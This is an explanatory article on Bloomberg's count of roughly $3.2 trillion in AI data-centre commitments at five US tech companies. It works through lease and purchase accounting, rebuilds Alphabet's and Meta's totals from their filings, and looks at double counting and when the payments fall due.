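# Big Tech's $3 trillion in AI spending commitments

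## What does it mean that Big Tech has committed $3 trillion to AI?

Five American technology companies have signed contracts committing them to pay more than $3 trillion in the coming years, largely for the data centres that run artificial intelligence. They are Alphabet (the owner of Google), Amazon, Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram), Microsoft and Oracle. Bloomberg calculated the figure by adding up the commitments that the companies disclose in their financial reports. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported Bloomberg's count on the technology news site The Next Web on 30 October 2026, the day Bloomberg published it.

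Bloomberg's tally of about $3.2 trillion has two parts. The first is $1.3 trillion in future leases, which are signed leases on data centres and other property that the owners have yet to hand over. The second is $1.9 trillion in other orders, mostly for equipment, construction and energy, but also for some things that have little to do with AI, such as content licences. Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion of the total. Some of the orders fall due within months and some of the leases run for 30 years, so the total covers many years of spending. Bloomberg's similar count in July came to about $2.4 trillion, but it covered only four companies and left out Oracle.

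### What an AI data centre needs

A data centre is a building full of computers that work around the clock for users elsewhere. Fortune (2026) describes today's AI systems as needing far more hardware and energy than earlier generations of software. A language model consists of billions of numbers, and the computer must multiply many of them to produce each answer. Specialised chips, such as Nvidia's graphics processors or Google's Tensor Processing Units, do these multiplications in parallel. Fast memory beside the chips holds the numbers, and networking equipment links thousands of chips so that they can share a single job. The building also needs cooling and a large, steady supply of electricity.

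Computers are the biggest cost. Alphabet plans to put about 60% of its 2026 capital spending into servers and 40% into data centres and networking equipment, according to S&P Global (2026). The longest contracts are for buildings, memory and power. Companies have to sign very expensive long-term agreements to secure memory and to rent and power the buildings, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). A company can build a data centre itself or rent one from a developer and install its own servers. Alphabet does both. It told investors in the *Risk Factors* of its 2025 annual report that it was entering "significant leasing arrangements" with outside operators to meet demand for training (building a model from data), inference (running the finished model for users) and ordinary cloud computing.

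The five companies use their data centres differently. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet run large cloud businesses, which rent out computing power by the hour or under multi-year contracts. They also use the same kind of machines to run their own products, including Amazon's shop, Microsoft's office software, and Alphabet's search engine and YouTube. Oracle, long known for database software, now rents computing power to AI developers on a large scale. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, are the biggest customers on these four companies' order books, according to *Ookla*, an IEEE ComSoc post about AI outages. Meta has no cloud business of that size. It uses its data centres mainly for its own social networks, advertising and AI models, though it plans to start renting out some of its AI computing power.

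### Spent, budgeted, promised and owed

News reports on AI spending draw on four quantities that are easy to confuse, because they all run to hundreds of billions of dollars and describe the same build-out. Alphabet's figures from mid-2026 show how much they can differ. In the table below, the capex, lease and debt figures come from Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the company's report to the US securities regulator for the quarter to 30 June. S&P Global reported the budget in July. The purchases figure comes from a Morgan Stanley analysis that Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) summarised.

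| Quantity | What it measures | Alphabet, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure (capex) | Money spent in a period on long-lived assets such as servers and data centres | $80.6 billion, January to June |
| Budget | What the company expects to spend on such assets this year | $195–205 billion for all of 2026 |
| Commitments | Contractual promises to pay for things not yet delivered or made available | $707 billion of purchases, $85.2 billion of leases |
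| Debt | Money borrowed and not yet repaid | $101.1 billion |

Commitments have also been growing much faster than spending. Alphabet's next quarterly filing shows that by the end of September, its purchase commitments had reached $924.4 billion and its leases not yet commenced had reached $130.5 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). That is a rise of about $263 billion in three months. Alphabet's capex over the same period was $51.4 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*).

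Big Tech's spending budgets are not binding. Companies call them "guidance" and revise them every quarter. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta began 2026 planning to spend a combined total of at least $640 billion that year. Their estimate for the year was $720–745 billion in July and $720–740 billion in October. Microsoft cut its own figure by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) includes a fifth company and puts the 2026 total at as much as $828 billion.

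A commitment is binding, at least on paper, but it is not debt. Axios compares it to a household's agreement to rent a holiday house for the next five summers, which a bank assessing a loan application will not treat like a mortgage. Accountants call such promises off-balance-sheet because a company discloses them in the notes to its accounts but does not record them as liabilities. The Bloomberg tally consists of these promises and excludes debt and leases already in force, according to *Big Technology Companies Allocate $3 Trillion to AI Spending*, the Arabic version of the Bloomberg story in the Saudi newspaper Al Eqtisadiah (2026). Morgan Stanley put those recorded obligations at about $770 billion for seven companies, including the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom.

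The best-known count of money actually spent comes from the Financial Times, which calculated in July 2026 that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had made $1.1 trillion of capital expenditure since 2023. Tom's Hardware's *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (2026) repeated the count and added that the four would spend "an additional" $745 billion in 2026. Adding the two figures, which gives $1.85 trillion by the end of the year, almost certainly counts the first half of 2026 twice, because $745 billion matches the top of the four companies' guidance for the whole year. By Fitzgerald's figures, the four spent a little over $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including $210 billion between July and September, so about $305 billion of the year's spending was already part of the $1.1 trillion. That leaves about $440 billion for the second half of the year,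 and a total of roughly $1.5 trillion.

The Bloomberg tally is nearly three times what four of the five companies spent in three and a half years. This comparison only gives a sense of scale, because the tally includes rent for the 2050s, while the spending figure covers money already spent.

### A chip order, from signature to payment

Each commitment in the total will pass through the company's accounts in stages, which differ for purchases and leases. For example, a hypothetical company might order $10 billion of AI servers in November 2026, receive them in May 2027 and pay for them in July 2027.

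When a company signs a $10 billion purchase contract, its balance sheet (the list of what it owns and owes) does not change, because the company has received nothing and owes nothing yet. If the contract is firm, the company discloses the $10 billion as a purchase commitment in a note to its accounts, where Bloomberg's journalists would find it. If the company paid a deposit, its balance sheet would change slightly, because it would record the deposit as an asset.

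When the servers arrive in May, the company records $10 billion of equipment and a $10 billion debt to the supplier. The order is no longer a commitment, because the supplier has delivered. It doesn't yet count as capex in the cash flow statement either, because companies report what they have paid there. At the end of June 2026, Alphabet had $29.1 billion of property and equipment on its books that it had not yet paid for, up from $10.6 billion a year earlier.

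When the company pays the supplier in July, its cash falls by $10 billion and the debt disappears. The $10 billion appears in the cash flow statement under purchases of property and equipment, which is what analysts usually mean by capex.

The purchase reduces profit later still. The company spreads the price over the years it expects to use the servers, recording a yearly charge called depreciation. Over five years, $10 billion of servers would reduce profit by $2 billion a year. When spending rises quickly, depreciation falls far behind it. In the first half of 2026, Alphabet paid $80.6 billion for property and equipment and recorded $13.6 billion of depreciation. A company can therefore report large profits while spending more cash than its business brings in, as Alphabet did this year.

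### A data centre lease, from signature to payment

Suppose the same company also signs a lease in November 2026 on a data centre that a developer has yet to build. The rent is $1 billion a year for 15 years, and the developer will hand over the building in January 2028.

US accounting rules distinguish a lease's inception from its commencement. According to *8.4 Recognition and Measurement*, a chapter of the accounting firm Deloitte's guide to the lease standard ASC 842, inception is the day the two sides agree on terms and take on enforceable rights and obligations. Commencement is the day the owner "makes an underlying asset available for use" by the tenant. The tenant records a liability only at commencement. Until then, investors see the lease only in a disclosure, which the tenant must make if the signed lease creates significant rights and obligations. In its June filing, Alphabet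 reported $85.2 billion of future payments on leases that had not commenced, which it described as "not yet recorded", and a recorded liability of $20.6 billion for leases already running.

So for 14 months the invented company's $15 billion of rent appears only in a note. When the developer hands over the building in January 2028, the company records a lease liability and an asset of about the same size, which is its right to use the building. The liability is less than $15 billion because the rules require the tenant to discount future payments, reducing each one according to how far off it is. At an interest rate of 4%, with rent due at the end of each year, 15 payments of $1 billion have a present value of about $11.1 billion. The Bloomberg tally leaves out leases already in force, so the whole $15 billion drops out of it on the day of the handover, before the company has paid any rent.

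For accounting purposes, a lease begins when the tenant gets access to the building, whatever start date the contract gives. In Deloitte's example, a shop's lease and rent formally begin on 30 June, but the landlord lets the tenant in on 1 March to fit out the space, so the accounting start date is 1 March. The same reasoning would apply to a data centre whose tenant moves in early to install servers.

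The rent itself mostly stays out of capex. Accountants divide leases into operating leases, which resemble ordinary renting, and finance leases, which resemble buying the asset on credit. Alphabet reports the cash it pays on operating leases among the costs of running the business. It reports the interest on finance leases there too, and the rest of those payments under financing, with debt repayments. None of these payments count as purchases of property and equipment, so if Alphabet fills a rented building with its own servers, only the servers are capex. Some other companies count leases differently. Microsoft's headline capex figure includes finance leases when they begin, and Meta's includes the principal it repays on them.

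### Why commitments and future capex do not add up

Adding the $3.2 trillion to the companies' planned capex for the next two years would overstate the full cost of the AI build-out, because it would count a large amount of money twice. Suppose the invented company's capex budget for 2027 is $30 billion. That budget includes the $10 billion of servers it ordered in November 2026, which will arrive and fall due in 2027, but the order is also part of its commitments at the end of 2026. Adding the order to the budget would give $40 billion, although the company will pay only $30 billion for equipment in 2027. The $15 billion lease, however, should be added if the company reports capex as Alphabet does, because the rent is then not in the capex budget. The correct total would be $45 billion, spread over more than 15 years.

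For the real companies, the overlap lies mainly in the $1.9 trillion of orders, and nobody outside them can measure it exactly. Some of those orders will never become capex, because electricity and content licences are running costs, and some future capex is not yet under contract. But the overlap must still be large. Fitzgerald's figures imply that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had $205 billion to $225 billion of their 2026 budgets left to spend after September, and by then they had very probably ordered the servers due to arrive before the new year.

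Published accounts sometimes mix commitments with spending plans as well. The Next Web's article on the July count, *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI*, listed about $900 billion of commitments at Alphabet and about $700 billion at Meta. The sentence that gave Meta's figure also included the $220 billion that Amazon had budgeted for capex in 2026. Amazon had already spent part of that budget by July, and part would pay for orders that also count as commitments.

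Past capex is safer to add because a purchase stops being a commitment once the supplier has delivered and the customer has paid. The $1.1 trillion that four companies had spent by June therefore does not overlap with the $3.2 trillion that five had promised by the autumn. Most orders that the companies received and paid for from July to September are in neither figure. Counting capex up to September would include them, but it would probably also count some of Microsoft's orders twice, because Bloomberg had to take its figures for Microsoft's purchase and construction orders from the annual report for the year that ended in June.

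## How is the total built up from the companies' filings?

Bloomberg added up the purchase commitments and the leases that had not yet started in each company's latest financial report. The only exception was Microsoft's purchase and construction orders, which came from its annual report to June, according to IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese account of the Bloomberg story. Oracle's latest quarter ended on 31 August because its financial year ends in May. The total therefore combines balances from at least three dates.

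Alphabet and Meta account for almost 60% of the total, and IT之家 and Stanciuc give individual totals only for these two companies. In the table below, Alphabet's September figures come from Rijo. Meta's come from 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026), a Chinese financial site's report on Meta's 22 October filing. Subtracting both companies' figures from Bloomberg's totals leaves a combined figure for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle.

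| $ billion | Purchase commitments | Leases not yet commenced | Total | Date | Total a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 924.4 | 130.5 | 1,054.9 | 30 September 2026 | 136.3 |
| Meta | 469.2 | 355.7 | 824.9 | 30 September 2026 | no figure |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, by subtraction | about 505 | about 815 | about 1,320 | mixed | no figure |
| All five | about 1,900 | about 1,300 | about 3,200 | mixed | no figure |

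Bloomberg's totals for purchase commitments and leases appear to be rounded to the nearest $100 billion, so each of the two subtractions could be about $50 billion too high or too low. Even so, the companies clearly differ in what they have signed. Alphabet leads the ranking because it accounts for almost half of the purchase commitments, though it has only a tenth of the leases. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together hold about 60% of the leases.

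### Rebuilding Alphabet's July figure

In July, Bloomberg put Alphabet's commitments at about $900 billion. Three numbers in Alphabet's filing for the quarter to 30 June reproduce that figure.

Alphabet's largest component by far is $811.0 billion of "purchase commitments and other contractual obligations", mainly for technical infrastructure and components. Leases that had not yet started, most of them on data centres, add $85.2 billion. Alphabet expected them to start between 2026 and 2031 and to run for between one and 26 years. The last component is a fixed commitment of about $5.8 billion under a short-term lease, which Alphabet signed in June and disclosed separately from the other leases. That lease had a start date in the third quarter. US accounting rules let a tenant keep a lease of 12 months or less off its balance sheet even after it starts.

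The three numbers add up to $902.0 billion, or $896.2 billion without the short-term lease. Both round to $900 billion, so the match doesn't show whether Bloomberg counted that lease.

The match suggests that Bloomberg left out two of Alphabet's commitments, since adding either would have taken the total above $920 billion. In June, Alphabet still had $24.2 billion to pay on leases already running. It had also promised a private company up to $20.0 billion of funding if the company reached certain operational and financial milestones.

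Anyone recalculating the total has to choose between two purchase figures in the same filing. The $811.0 billion appears in management's discussion of the company's finances and includes open purchase orders, some of them due within months. The $707.0 billion, which Morgan Stanley used, appears in the notes to the accounts and covers only contracts with more than a year left to run. The smaller figure is almost certainly part of the larger one, so adding them would count the long contracts twice. The $104.0 billion difference would then be orders with a year or less to run.

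The choice of measure matters even more in comparisons with 2025. At the end of September 2025, the only commitments in Alphabet's notes were $7.7 billion of content licences. Comparing the $707.0 billion with that amount would make Alphabet's commitments appear to have grown more than 90-fold in nine months. On the broader measure, Alphabet already had $93.7 billion of purchase commitments then, mostly orders due within a year.

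### Did Alphabet's commitments grow almost eightfold?

Stanciuc reported that Alphabet's commitments in October were nearly eight times their level a year earlier, and the filings support this. At the end of September 2025, Alphabet had $93.7 billion of purchase commitments and $42.6 billion of leases that had not yet started, for a total of $136.3 billion. A year later, it had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments and $130.5 billion of such leases, for a total of $1,054.9 billion, or 7.7 times as much.

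Alphabet's purchases grew almost tenfold and made up about 90% of the $919 billion it added, while its leases roughly tripled.

The July report in The Next Web gave a lower total, $902 billion, but a higher multiple, about nine times. Both multiples can be right because they start from different dates. A ninefold rise to $902 billion implies commitments of about $100 billion in mid-2025. By September 2025, the starting point for the October comparison, the total had reached $136.3 billion, about a third more.

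The growth was also very uneven over the year. 华尔街见闻's *谷歌未来支出承诺飙升至8110亿美元*, another Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says Alphabet's purchase commitments rose by nearly $500 billion between March and June. That implies they were a little over $311 billion at the end of March. The table below shows how commitments changed for Alphabet and for Meta, whose figures begin in March 2026.

| $ billion | 30 September 2025 | 31 March 2026 | 30 June 2026 | 30 September 2026 |
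|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, purchase commitments | 93.7 | just over 311 | 811.0 | 924.4 |
| Alphabet, leases not yet commenced | 42.6 | no figure | 85.2 | 130.5 |
| Meta, purchase commitments | no figure | 237.7 | 349.3 | 454.5 |
| Meta, leases not yet commenced | no figure | 182.9 | 279.0 | 355.7 |

About 60% of the year's increase in Alphabet's purchase commitments came in the three months to June. In the next three months they rose by $113.4 billion, less than a quarter as much. Alphabet's leases grew faster after June, by a net $45.3 billion in three months, compared with $42.6 billion in the previous nine.

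These are net changes. Suppliers were delivering on older orders throughout the quarter, so Alphabet must have agreed to more than $113.4 billion of new purchases between July and September.

The table also corrects the earlier figure of a roughly $263 billion rise in Alphabet's commitments between June and September, which compared September's full total with the narrower $707.0 billion for June. With the full purchase figure for both dates, the rise was about $159 billion, or $153 billion if the June total includes the short-term lease. The $924.4 billion is very probably the full figure. If it covered only the longer contracts, Alphabet's shorter orders would add to it, and the total would almost certainly be more than eight times the 2025 level.

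### The unexplained $25 billion

Rijo also puts Alphabet's September commitments at $1.08 trillion in total, about $25 billion more than the sum of its purchases and the leases that have not yet started. Allowing for rounding, the missing item is worth between $20 billion and $30 billion.

The most likely explanation for the gap is the rent still due on leases that have already begun, which was $24.2 billion in June. This rent is a contractual payment, so it fits in a list of future obligations. Two other items in the June filing are about the right size: $20.0 billion of conditional funding for the private company, and an estimated $24.1 billion of future backstops, on which Alphabet had not yet agreed final terms. Both depend on later events, so they fit less well in a total of firm commitments. Alphabet's existing backstops and guarantees, at $98.5 billion in September, are far too large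 to explain the gap.

If running leases explain the difference between the two totals, then $1,054.9 billion is the right figure for the Bloomberg tally, which leaves such leases out. The reported rise of nearly eight times also supports that figure. Alphabet had $20.4 billion left to pay on running leases in September 2025, and including such leases in both years would give a rise of only 6.9 times. The difference between the two totals is about 2% of Alphabet's commitments and less than 1% of the tally.

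### Meta's rise from $700 billion to $825 billion

Meta's total depends on the cut-off date. Bloomberg reported in July that Meta had committed nearly $700 billion. 凤凰网's *Meta开启AI超级投入，未来支出承诺逼近7000亿美元* (2026), which drew on Bloomberg's story, breaks that figure into $349.3 billion of non-cancellable contracts and about $347 billion of leases. Meta signed some $68 billion of those leases in July, after the quarter had ended. Companies often disclose large deals like these in the previous quarter's filing so that investors don't have to wait three months to learn of them. The lease balance on 30 June was $278.99 billion, according to Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet*.

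Meta's commitments therefore came to $628.3 billion at the end of June and $696.3 billion with the July leases.

In October, 金融界 reported a total of about $825 billion for Meta, made up of $454.5 billion of non-cancellable contracts, $355.7 billion of leases not yet commenced and up to $14.7 billion of cloud computing that Meta has agreed to buy over five years. Meta may pay less for the cloud computing if the provider sells unused capacity to other customers, according to InternetUA's *Meta готується витратити рекордні $825 млрд на інфраструктуру штучного інтелекту* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same filing. Without the cloud agreement, Meta's total is $810.2 billion, which still fits Stanciuc's "more than $800B".

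Meta's total rose 18% between Bloomberg's two headline figures, from $696.3 billion in the summer to $824.9 billion. Between the quarter-end balances, it rose 29%, from $628.3 billion to $810.2 billion. The quarter-end balances better measure how much Meta added between July and September, because Bloomberg's first figure already included July's leases.

The July deals also account for most of the quarter's growth in leases. Meta's lease total at the end of September was only about $9 billion higher than the total that already included those deals. Meta may have signed more than $9 billion of new leases in August and September, because any lease that started in those months would have dropped out of the total. Its other contracts grew by $105.2 billion over the quarter, almost as much as in the previous quarter.

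As a result, leases fell from half of Meta's commitments in the July total to 43% in the October one, which matches Stanciuc's description of "a bit under half". The Next Web reported in July that Meta's leases were worth roughly eight times as much as a year earlier, which implies something over $40 billion in mid-2025. Since March 2026, both Meta's leases and its other contracts have almost doubled.

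The leases also run well past 2036, the end date reported by InternetUA. Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note to its accounts for the quarter to March, gives 2036 as the latest start date, with terms of up to 30 years. A 30-year lease starting that year would run until 2066.

### Comparing the July and October tallies

Bloomberg's tally rose from about $2.4 trillion in July to about $3.2 trillion in October, partly because the July tally left out Oracle. The increase of roughly $800 billion therefore includes all of Oracle's commitments, including any it signed before July.

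| $ billion | July tally | October tally | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 902 | 1,055 | +153 |
| Meta | 696 | 825 | +129 |
| Microsoft and Amazon in July; Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle in October | about 800 | about 1,320 | about +520 |
| Total | about 2,400 | about 3,200 | about +800 |

Alphabet and Meta added about $280 billion between them, an increase of nearly 18%. The remaining $520 billion comes from Oracle's commitments and any growth at Microsoft and Amazon. Neither Stanciuc nor IT之家 gives a separate figure for Oracle, so its share has to be estimated.

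If Microsoft's and Amazon's commitments did not change, Oracle's would be about $520 billion, or roughly two-thirds of the apparent increase, and the commitments of the four companies in the July tally would have grown by about 12%. If Microsoft's and Amazon's commitments instead grew as fast as Alphabet's and Meta's, they would have added about $140 billion, leaving about $380 billion for Oracle. Oracle's inclusion would then explain just under half of the increase, and the original four companies' commitments would have grown by nearly 18%.

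| | Microsoft and Amazon unchanged | Microsoft and Amazon grew by nearly 18% |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle's commitments | about $520 billion | about $380 billion |
| Oracle's share of the $800 billion increase | about 65% | about 47% |
| Growth of the original four companies | about $280 billion, or 12% | about $420 billion, or 18% |

The best estimate is therefore that Oracle's inclusion explains between half and two-thirds of the apparent increase, and that the other four companies' commitments grew by 12% to 18% in three months. At 12% a quarter, their commitments would grow by more than half in a year, and at 18% they would almost double.

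Microsoft's reporting makes the lower end of the growth range somewhat more likely. If the July tally already used Microsoft's annual report for the year to June, its purchase and construction orders are the same in both tallies, and only its leases could have added to the total. Amazon's commitments would then have had to grow unusually fast for Microsoft and Amazon together to match Alphabet and Meta.

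These estimates are rough for two reasons. Rounding in the published totals could move Oracle's figure by $100 billion or so in either direction. The July tally may also have included Amazon's $220 billion capex budget, which The Next Web listed alongside the other companies' commitments. This is unlikely, because the article described the $2.4 trillion as purchase commitments, contractual obligations and leases. If the budget was included, the four companies' true commitments in July would have been about $2.2 trillion, and their growth since then would be $220 billion higher.

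Microsoft's orders could also distort later comparisons. If the company continues to update them only in its annual report, everything it has ordered since June 2026, minus what suppliers have delivered, will be added to the total all at once in the summer of 2027.

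## What does the total leave out, and what does it overstate?

Bloomberg's $3.2 trillion covers only the five companies' commitments. Their full obligations are larger because they also include debts, leases already under way and guarantees. In other respects the figure is too high, because it includes some orders unrelated to AI, may include some machines twice, and gives a dollar of rent due in 2055 the same value as a dollar due next month. Timing makes the biggest difference. At an interest rate of 5%, the promised payments are worth roughly $2.5 trillion today.

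### Debts, running leases and guarantees

Nobody has published a complete list of the excluded obligations for all five companies. Reuters' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026) put the five companies' recorded liabilities for leases already running at roughly $285 billion in August. Alphabet's June filing gives enough detail to list that company's main exclusions.

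| Alphabet's obligations outside the tally, 30 June 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Long-term debt | 101.1 |
| Backstops and guarantees already given, maximum payout | 51.4 |
| Equipment and property received but not yet paid for | 29.1 |
| Rent still due on running leases | 24.2 |
| Further backstops, terms not yet final | 24.1 |
| Funding for a private company if it meets certain milestones | 20.0 |
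| Total | 249.9 |

The total is 28% of the $902 billion that Bloomberg counted for Alphabet at the time. The items differ in how likely Alphabet is to pay them. It must repay its debt, while a backstop costs it nothing unless another company defaults. Adding debt to an estimate of what the AI build-out will cost can also count the same spending twice, because much of the borrowed money has already paid for equipment included in earlier capex figures.

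Backstops are the fastest-growing item that the total leaves out. Alphabet's backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment had reached $98.5 billion by the end of September, according to Rijo. That is nearly double the June figure, while the commitments included in the total grew by 17%. The $24.1 billion of further backstops would account for about half of the increase in Alphabet's backstops and guarantees if Alphabet settled their terms by the end of September.

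The total also leaves out some spending on electricity. Alphabet excludes energy agreements that have no fixed or minimum purchase, and counts only the minimum where a contract's terms vary. Meta has similar agreements for clean and renewable energy, lasting three to 25 years, but gives no amount for them in its *Commitments and Contingencies* note because the cost depends on how much power it buys. The companies will almost certainly spend money under these contracts, but they have not committed to a particular sum.

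Some large obligations are unrelated to AI but will draw on the same cash. Meta will pay US states and territories up to about $18.6 billion, most of it over ten years, to settle litigation over teenagers' mental health and some privacy claims (Rijo, 2026, *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows*). A New Mexico judge also imposed a $25 billion penalty on Meta in October, which the company intends to appeal.

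### Orders that are not for data centres

The total includes some spending on things other than AI infrastructure. Stanciuc cites Meta's hardware orders and the content deals at Alphabet and Amazon. Meta's hardware orders are for consumer products from its Reality Labs division, such as virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses. Outsiders cannot subtract these orders because Meta reports them together with its cloud, server and data centre contracts. Most of the combined sum, however, relates to AI infrastructure.

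Alphabet's content licences came to $7.7 billion at the end of 2025, according to its *Commitments and Contingencies* note for that year. That is less than 1% of Alphabet's current commitments. Amazon's licences and Meta's headsets could be several times larger without changing the total much, since removing $100 billion of such orders would lower it by only 3%.

Alphabet's orders also include parts for products it plans to sell. Its long-term supply agreements cover components for "inventory" as well as its own infrastructure, and it now sells systems built around its Tensor Processing Units. Its inventory rose from $2.4 billion to $10.0 billion in the first half of 2026. Chips bought for resale are still part of the AI build-out, but they will run in customers' data centres, and Alphabet should recover their cost when it sells them. Alphabet does not disclose how much of the $924.4 billion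 is for resale.

### Other counts near $3 trillion

Two other counts published in August 2026 came to about $3 trillion, but both included more companies than Bloomberg's. Morgan Stanley covered the same five, plus the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom. According to Axios, the bank found $1.1 trillion of leases at the five and $1.7 trillion of purchase commitments at all seven, which add up to $2.8 trillion.

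The Wall Street Journal's Peter Rudegeair and Peter Santilli counted "some $3 trillion" in commitments in the footnotes of nine companies' latest filings. FlowingData's *Trillions of dollars in AI spending not in the balance sheet yet* quotes their main findings. The total was about three times what the companies owed on existing leases and long-term borrowings, which implies existing obligations of around $1 trillion. The nine include Nvidia, Broadcom, the chipmaker AMD and Elon Musk's SpaceX, according to the data provider MacroMicro. A market summary, SentiSense's *Big Tech's $3 Trillion Hidden AI Commitments Spotlight Investment Surge*, splits the total into about $1.2 trillion of leases and $1.9 trillion of purchases.

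Other analysts counted only leases that had not yet begun. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the credit-rating agency Moody's had found $662 billion in such leases at the five companies Bloomberg counted. Reuters found $1.09 trillion in August.

| Count | Companies | Leases not yet commenced | Purchase commitments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's, February 2026 | The five | $662 billion | not counted | $662 billion |
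| Bloomberg, July | The five without Oracle | no figure | no figure | about $2.4 trillion |
| Reuters, August | The five | $1.09 trillion | not counted | $1.09 trillion |
| Morgan Stanley, August | The five, Nvidia and Broadcom | $1.1 trillion | $1.7 trillion | $2.8 trillion |
| Wall Street Journal, August | The five, Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD and SpaceX | about $1.2 trillion | about $1.9 trillion | about $3 trillion |
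| Bloomberg, October | The five | $1.3 trillion | $1.9 trillion | about $3.2 trillion |

The similar totals suggest that Bloomberg added up the numbers correctly, but all these counts rely on the companies' own filings and share any flaws in them. MacroMicro reports that the four largest cloud companies accounted for $2.4 trillion of the Journal's total, the same as in Bloomberg's July tally. The other five companies therefore had $600 billion to $700 billion together, enough to include the $380 billion to $520 billion estimated earlier for Oracle.

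The lease counts also measure growth more cleanly than Bloomberg's two tallies, because they include Oracle throughout. The five companies' leases that had not yet started rose by about a fifth between the August and October counts, and have roughly doubled since the February count.

Two counts from July were much lower. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei found $1.65 trillion of off-balance-sheet obligations at US technology giants, compared with $1.35 trillion on their balance sheets, and Moody's put off-balance-sheet deals at $1.2 trillion, according to Fortune (2026). Nikkei's balance-sheet figure is far above the $770 billion in Morgan Stanley's analysis, so the two must cover different companies or debts.

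### Why the companies' figures are hard to compare

The choice of definition can change a company's total by $100 billion. Alphabet's June filing gives two purchase figures. Morgan Stanley used the $707.0 billion figure, which leaves out shorter orders, and Bloomberg used the full $811.0 billion. 华尔街见闻's *美国四大科技巨头竞逐AI，支出承诺总计超2万亿美元*, a Chinese summary of the Bloomberg story, gives Bloomberg's exact July total for Alphabet as $902 billion. Bloomberg must therefore also have counted the $5.8 billion short-term lease. Morgan Stanley's purchase total would have been about $1.8 trillion instead of $1.7 trillion if it had used Bloomberg's definition for Alphabet.

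Comparisons over time can go wrong in the same way. Axios, citing Morgan Stanley, compares Alphabet's $707 billion with $72.5 billion in 2025. The earlier number probably comes from a broader measure, because the corresponding note for the end of 2025 listed only the content licences. The two numbers therefore do not show exactly how much Alphabet's commitments grew.

Such comparisons were easier when the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required most listed companies to include a standard table in their annual reports. It had separate rows for debt, leases, purchase obligations and other long-term liabilities, and showed how much of each fell due within one year, in one to three years, in three to five years and later. The SEC dropped the requirement in November 2020, partly because much of the information appeared elsewhere in the accounts. Companies must still discuss their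 material cash requirements, but they have more freedom in how they present them.

The five companies use that freedom differently. Meta reports contracts it cannot cancel and says how much falls due in the current year and the next. Alphabet's broader figure includes open purchase orders, and the company reports only the short-term part separately. Microsoft updates its purchase and construction orders once a year. They also treat uncertain payments differently. The $825 billion reported for Meta includes up to $14.7 billion of cloud computing that it may not have to buy in full, whereas Alphabet lists its $20.0 billion of conditional funding separately from its purchase commitments.

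These differences make small gaps between companies meaningless, but they probably don't change the order of the top two. If Alphabet's shorter contracts were still worth about $104 billion in September, leaving them out would reduce its total to about $950 billion, still well above Meta's.

### Does the tally count the same machines twice?

When one of the five companies rents computing power from another, the tally can count the same servers twice. Suppose Meta agrees to rent capacity from Google for $10 billion, and Google orders $6 billion of servers to provide it. Both companies report their commitments, so the tally rises by $16 billion. But Google will pay for the servers out of Meta's rent, so together they will pay outsiders far less than that.

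The overlap in this example is $6 billion, because the rest of Meta's payment covers Google's other costs and its profit. The overlap is also temporary, because Google's commitment ends when the servers arrive, while Meta's lasts until Google has provided the service.

Such contracts exist. In August 2025, news outlets reported that Meta had agreed to rent cloud capacity from Google for more than $10 billion over six years. Meta's filings don't name its suppliers, but they list cloud capacity from other companies first among its purchase commitments. If Meta still owed the full $10 billion and the separate $14.7 billion cloud agreement were also with one of the other four, the two contracts would total about $25 billion. Even if every dollar overlapped with the suppliers' own orders, the overlap would be less than 1% of the tally.

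Meta may have larger contracts with the other four that it has not made public. A rough calculation shows how much they could matter:

- Meta has $469.2 billion of purchase commitments, including the $14.7 billion agreement. If all of that were rent for capacity at the other four, and all of it matched orders those companies had yet to pay for, the overlap would be 15% of the tally. This is an extreme upper limit, since Meta also buys its own servers and consumer hardware.
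- If half of Meta's purchase commitments were for cloud capacity, half of that came from the other four, and 60% of the rent matched servers still on order, the overlap would be about $70 billion, or 2% of the tally.

The second case is only an illustration, but it is closer to what Meta's disclosures suggest. Renting capacity from neoclouds, newer companies that specialise in renting out AI computing, causes no double counting because the tally excludes their orders. Contracts among Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Alphabet could cause some. So could sales of Alphabet's AI chips to any of the other four companies, because the tally would include both Alphabet's order for the components and the buyer's order for the finished systems.

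The Morgan Stanley and Wall Street Journal totals probably include more double counting than Bloomberg's because they cover chipmakers. If Microsoft orders Nvidia processors and Nvidia orders the memory that goes into them, both orders count, even though Microsoft's payment will cover the memory. Bloomberg avoids this by leaving out Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD.

### When the money falls due

Alphabet's purchases fall due much sooner than the longest leases in the tally. In June, $200.7 billion of its $811.0 billion in purchase commitments was due within about a year. About half of that, $104.0 billion, was in orders with no more than a year to run, and the other $96.7 billion was the next year's payments on longer contracts.

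That left $610.3 billion for later years. Alphabet expects to complete most of its supply agreements and content licences by the end of 2030, though some of its energy contracts run until 2054. If it paid the $610.3 billion evenly between mid-2027 and the end of 2030, it would pay about $174 billion a year. Its capex budget for 2026 is $195 billion to $205 billion. Its June orders therefore committed it to spending at close to its current pace for another four and a half years. Orders placed since then have raised the amount.

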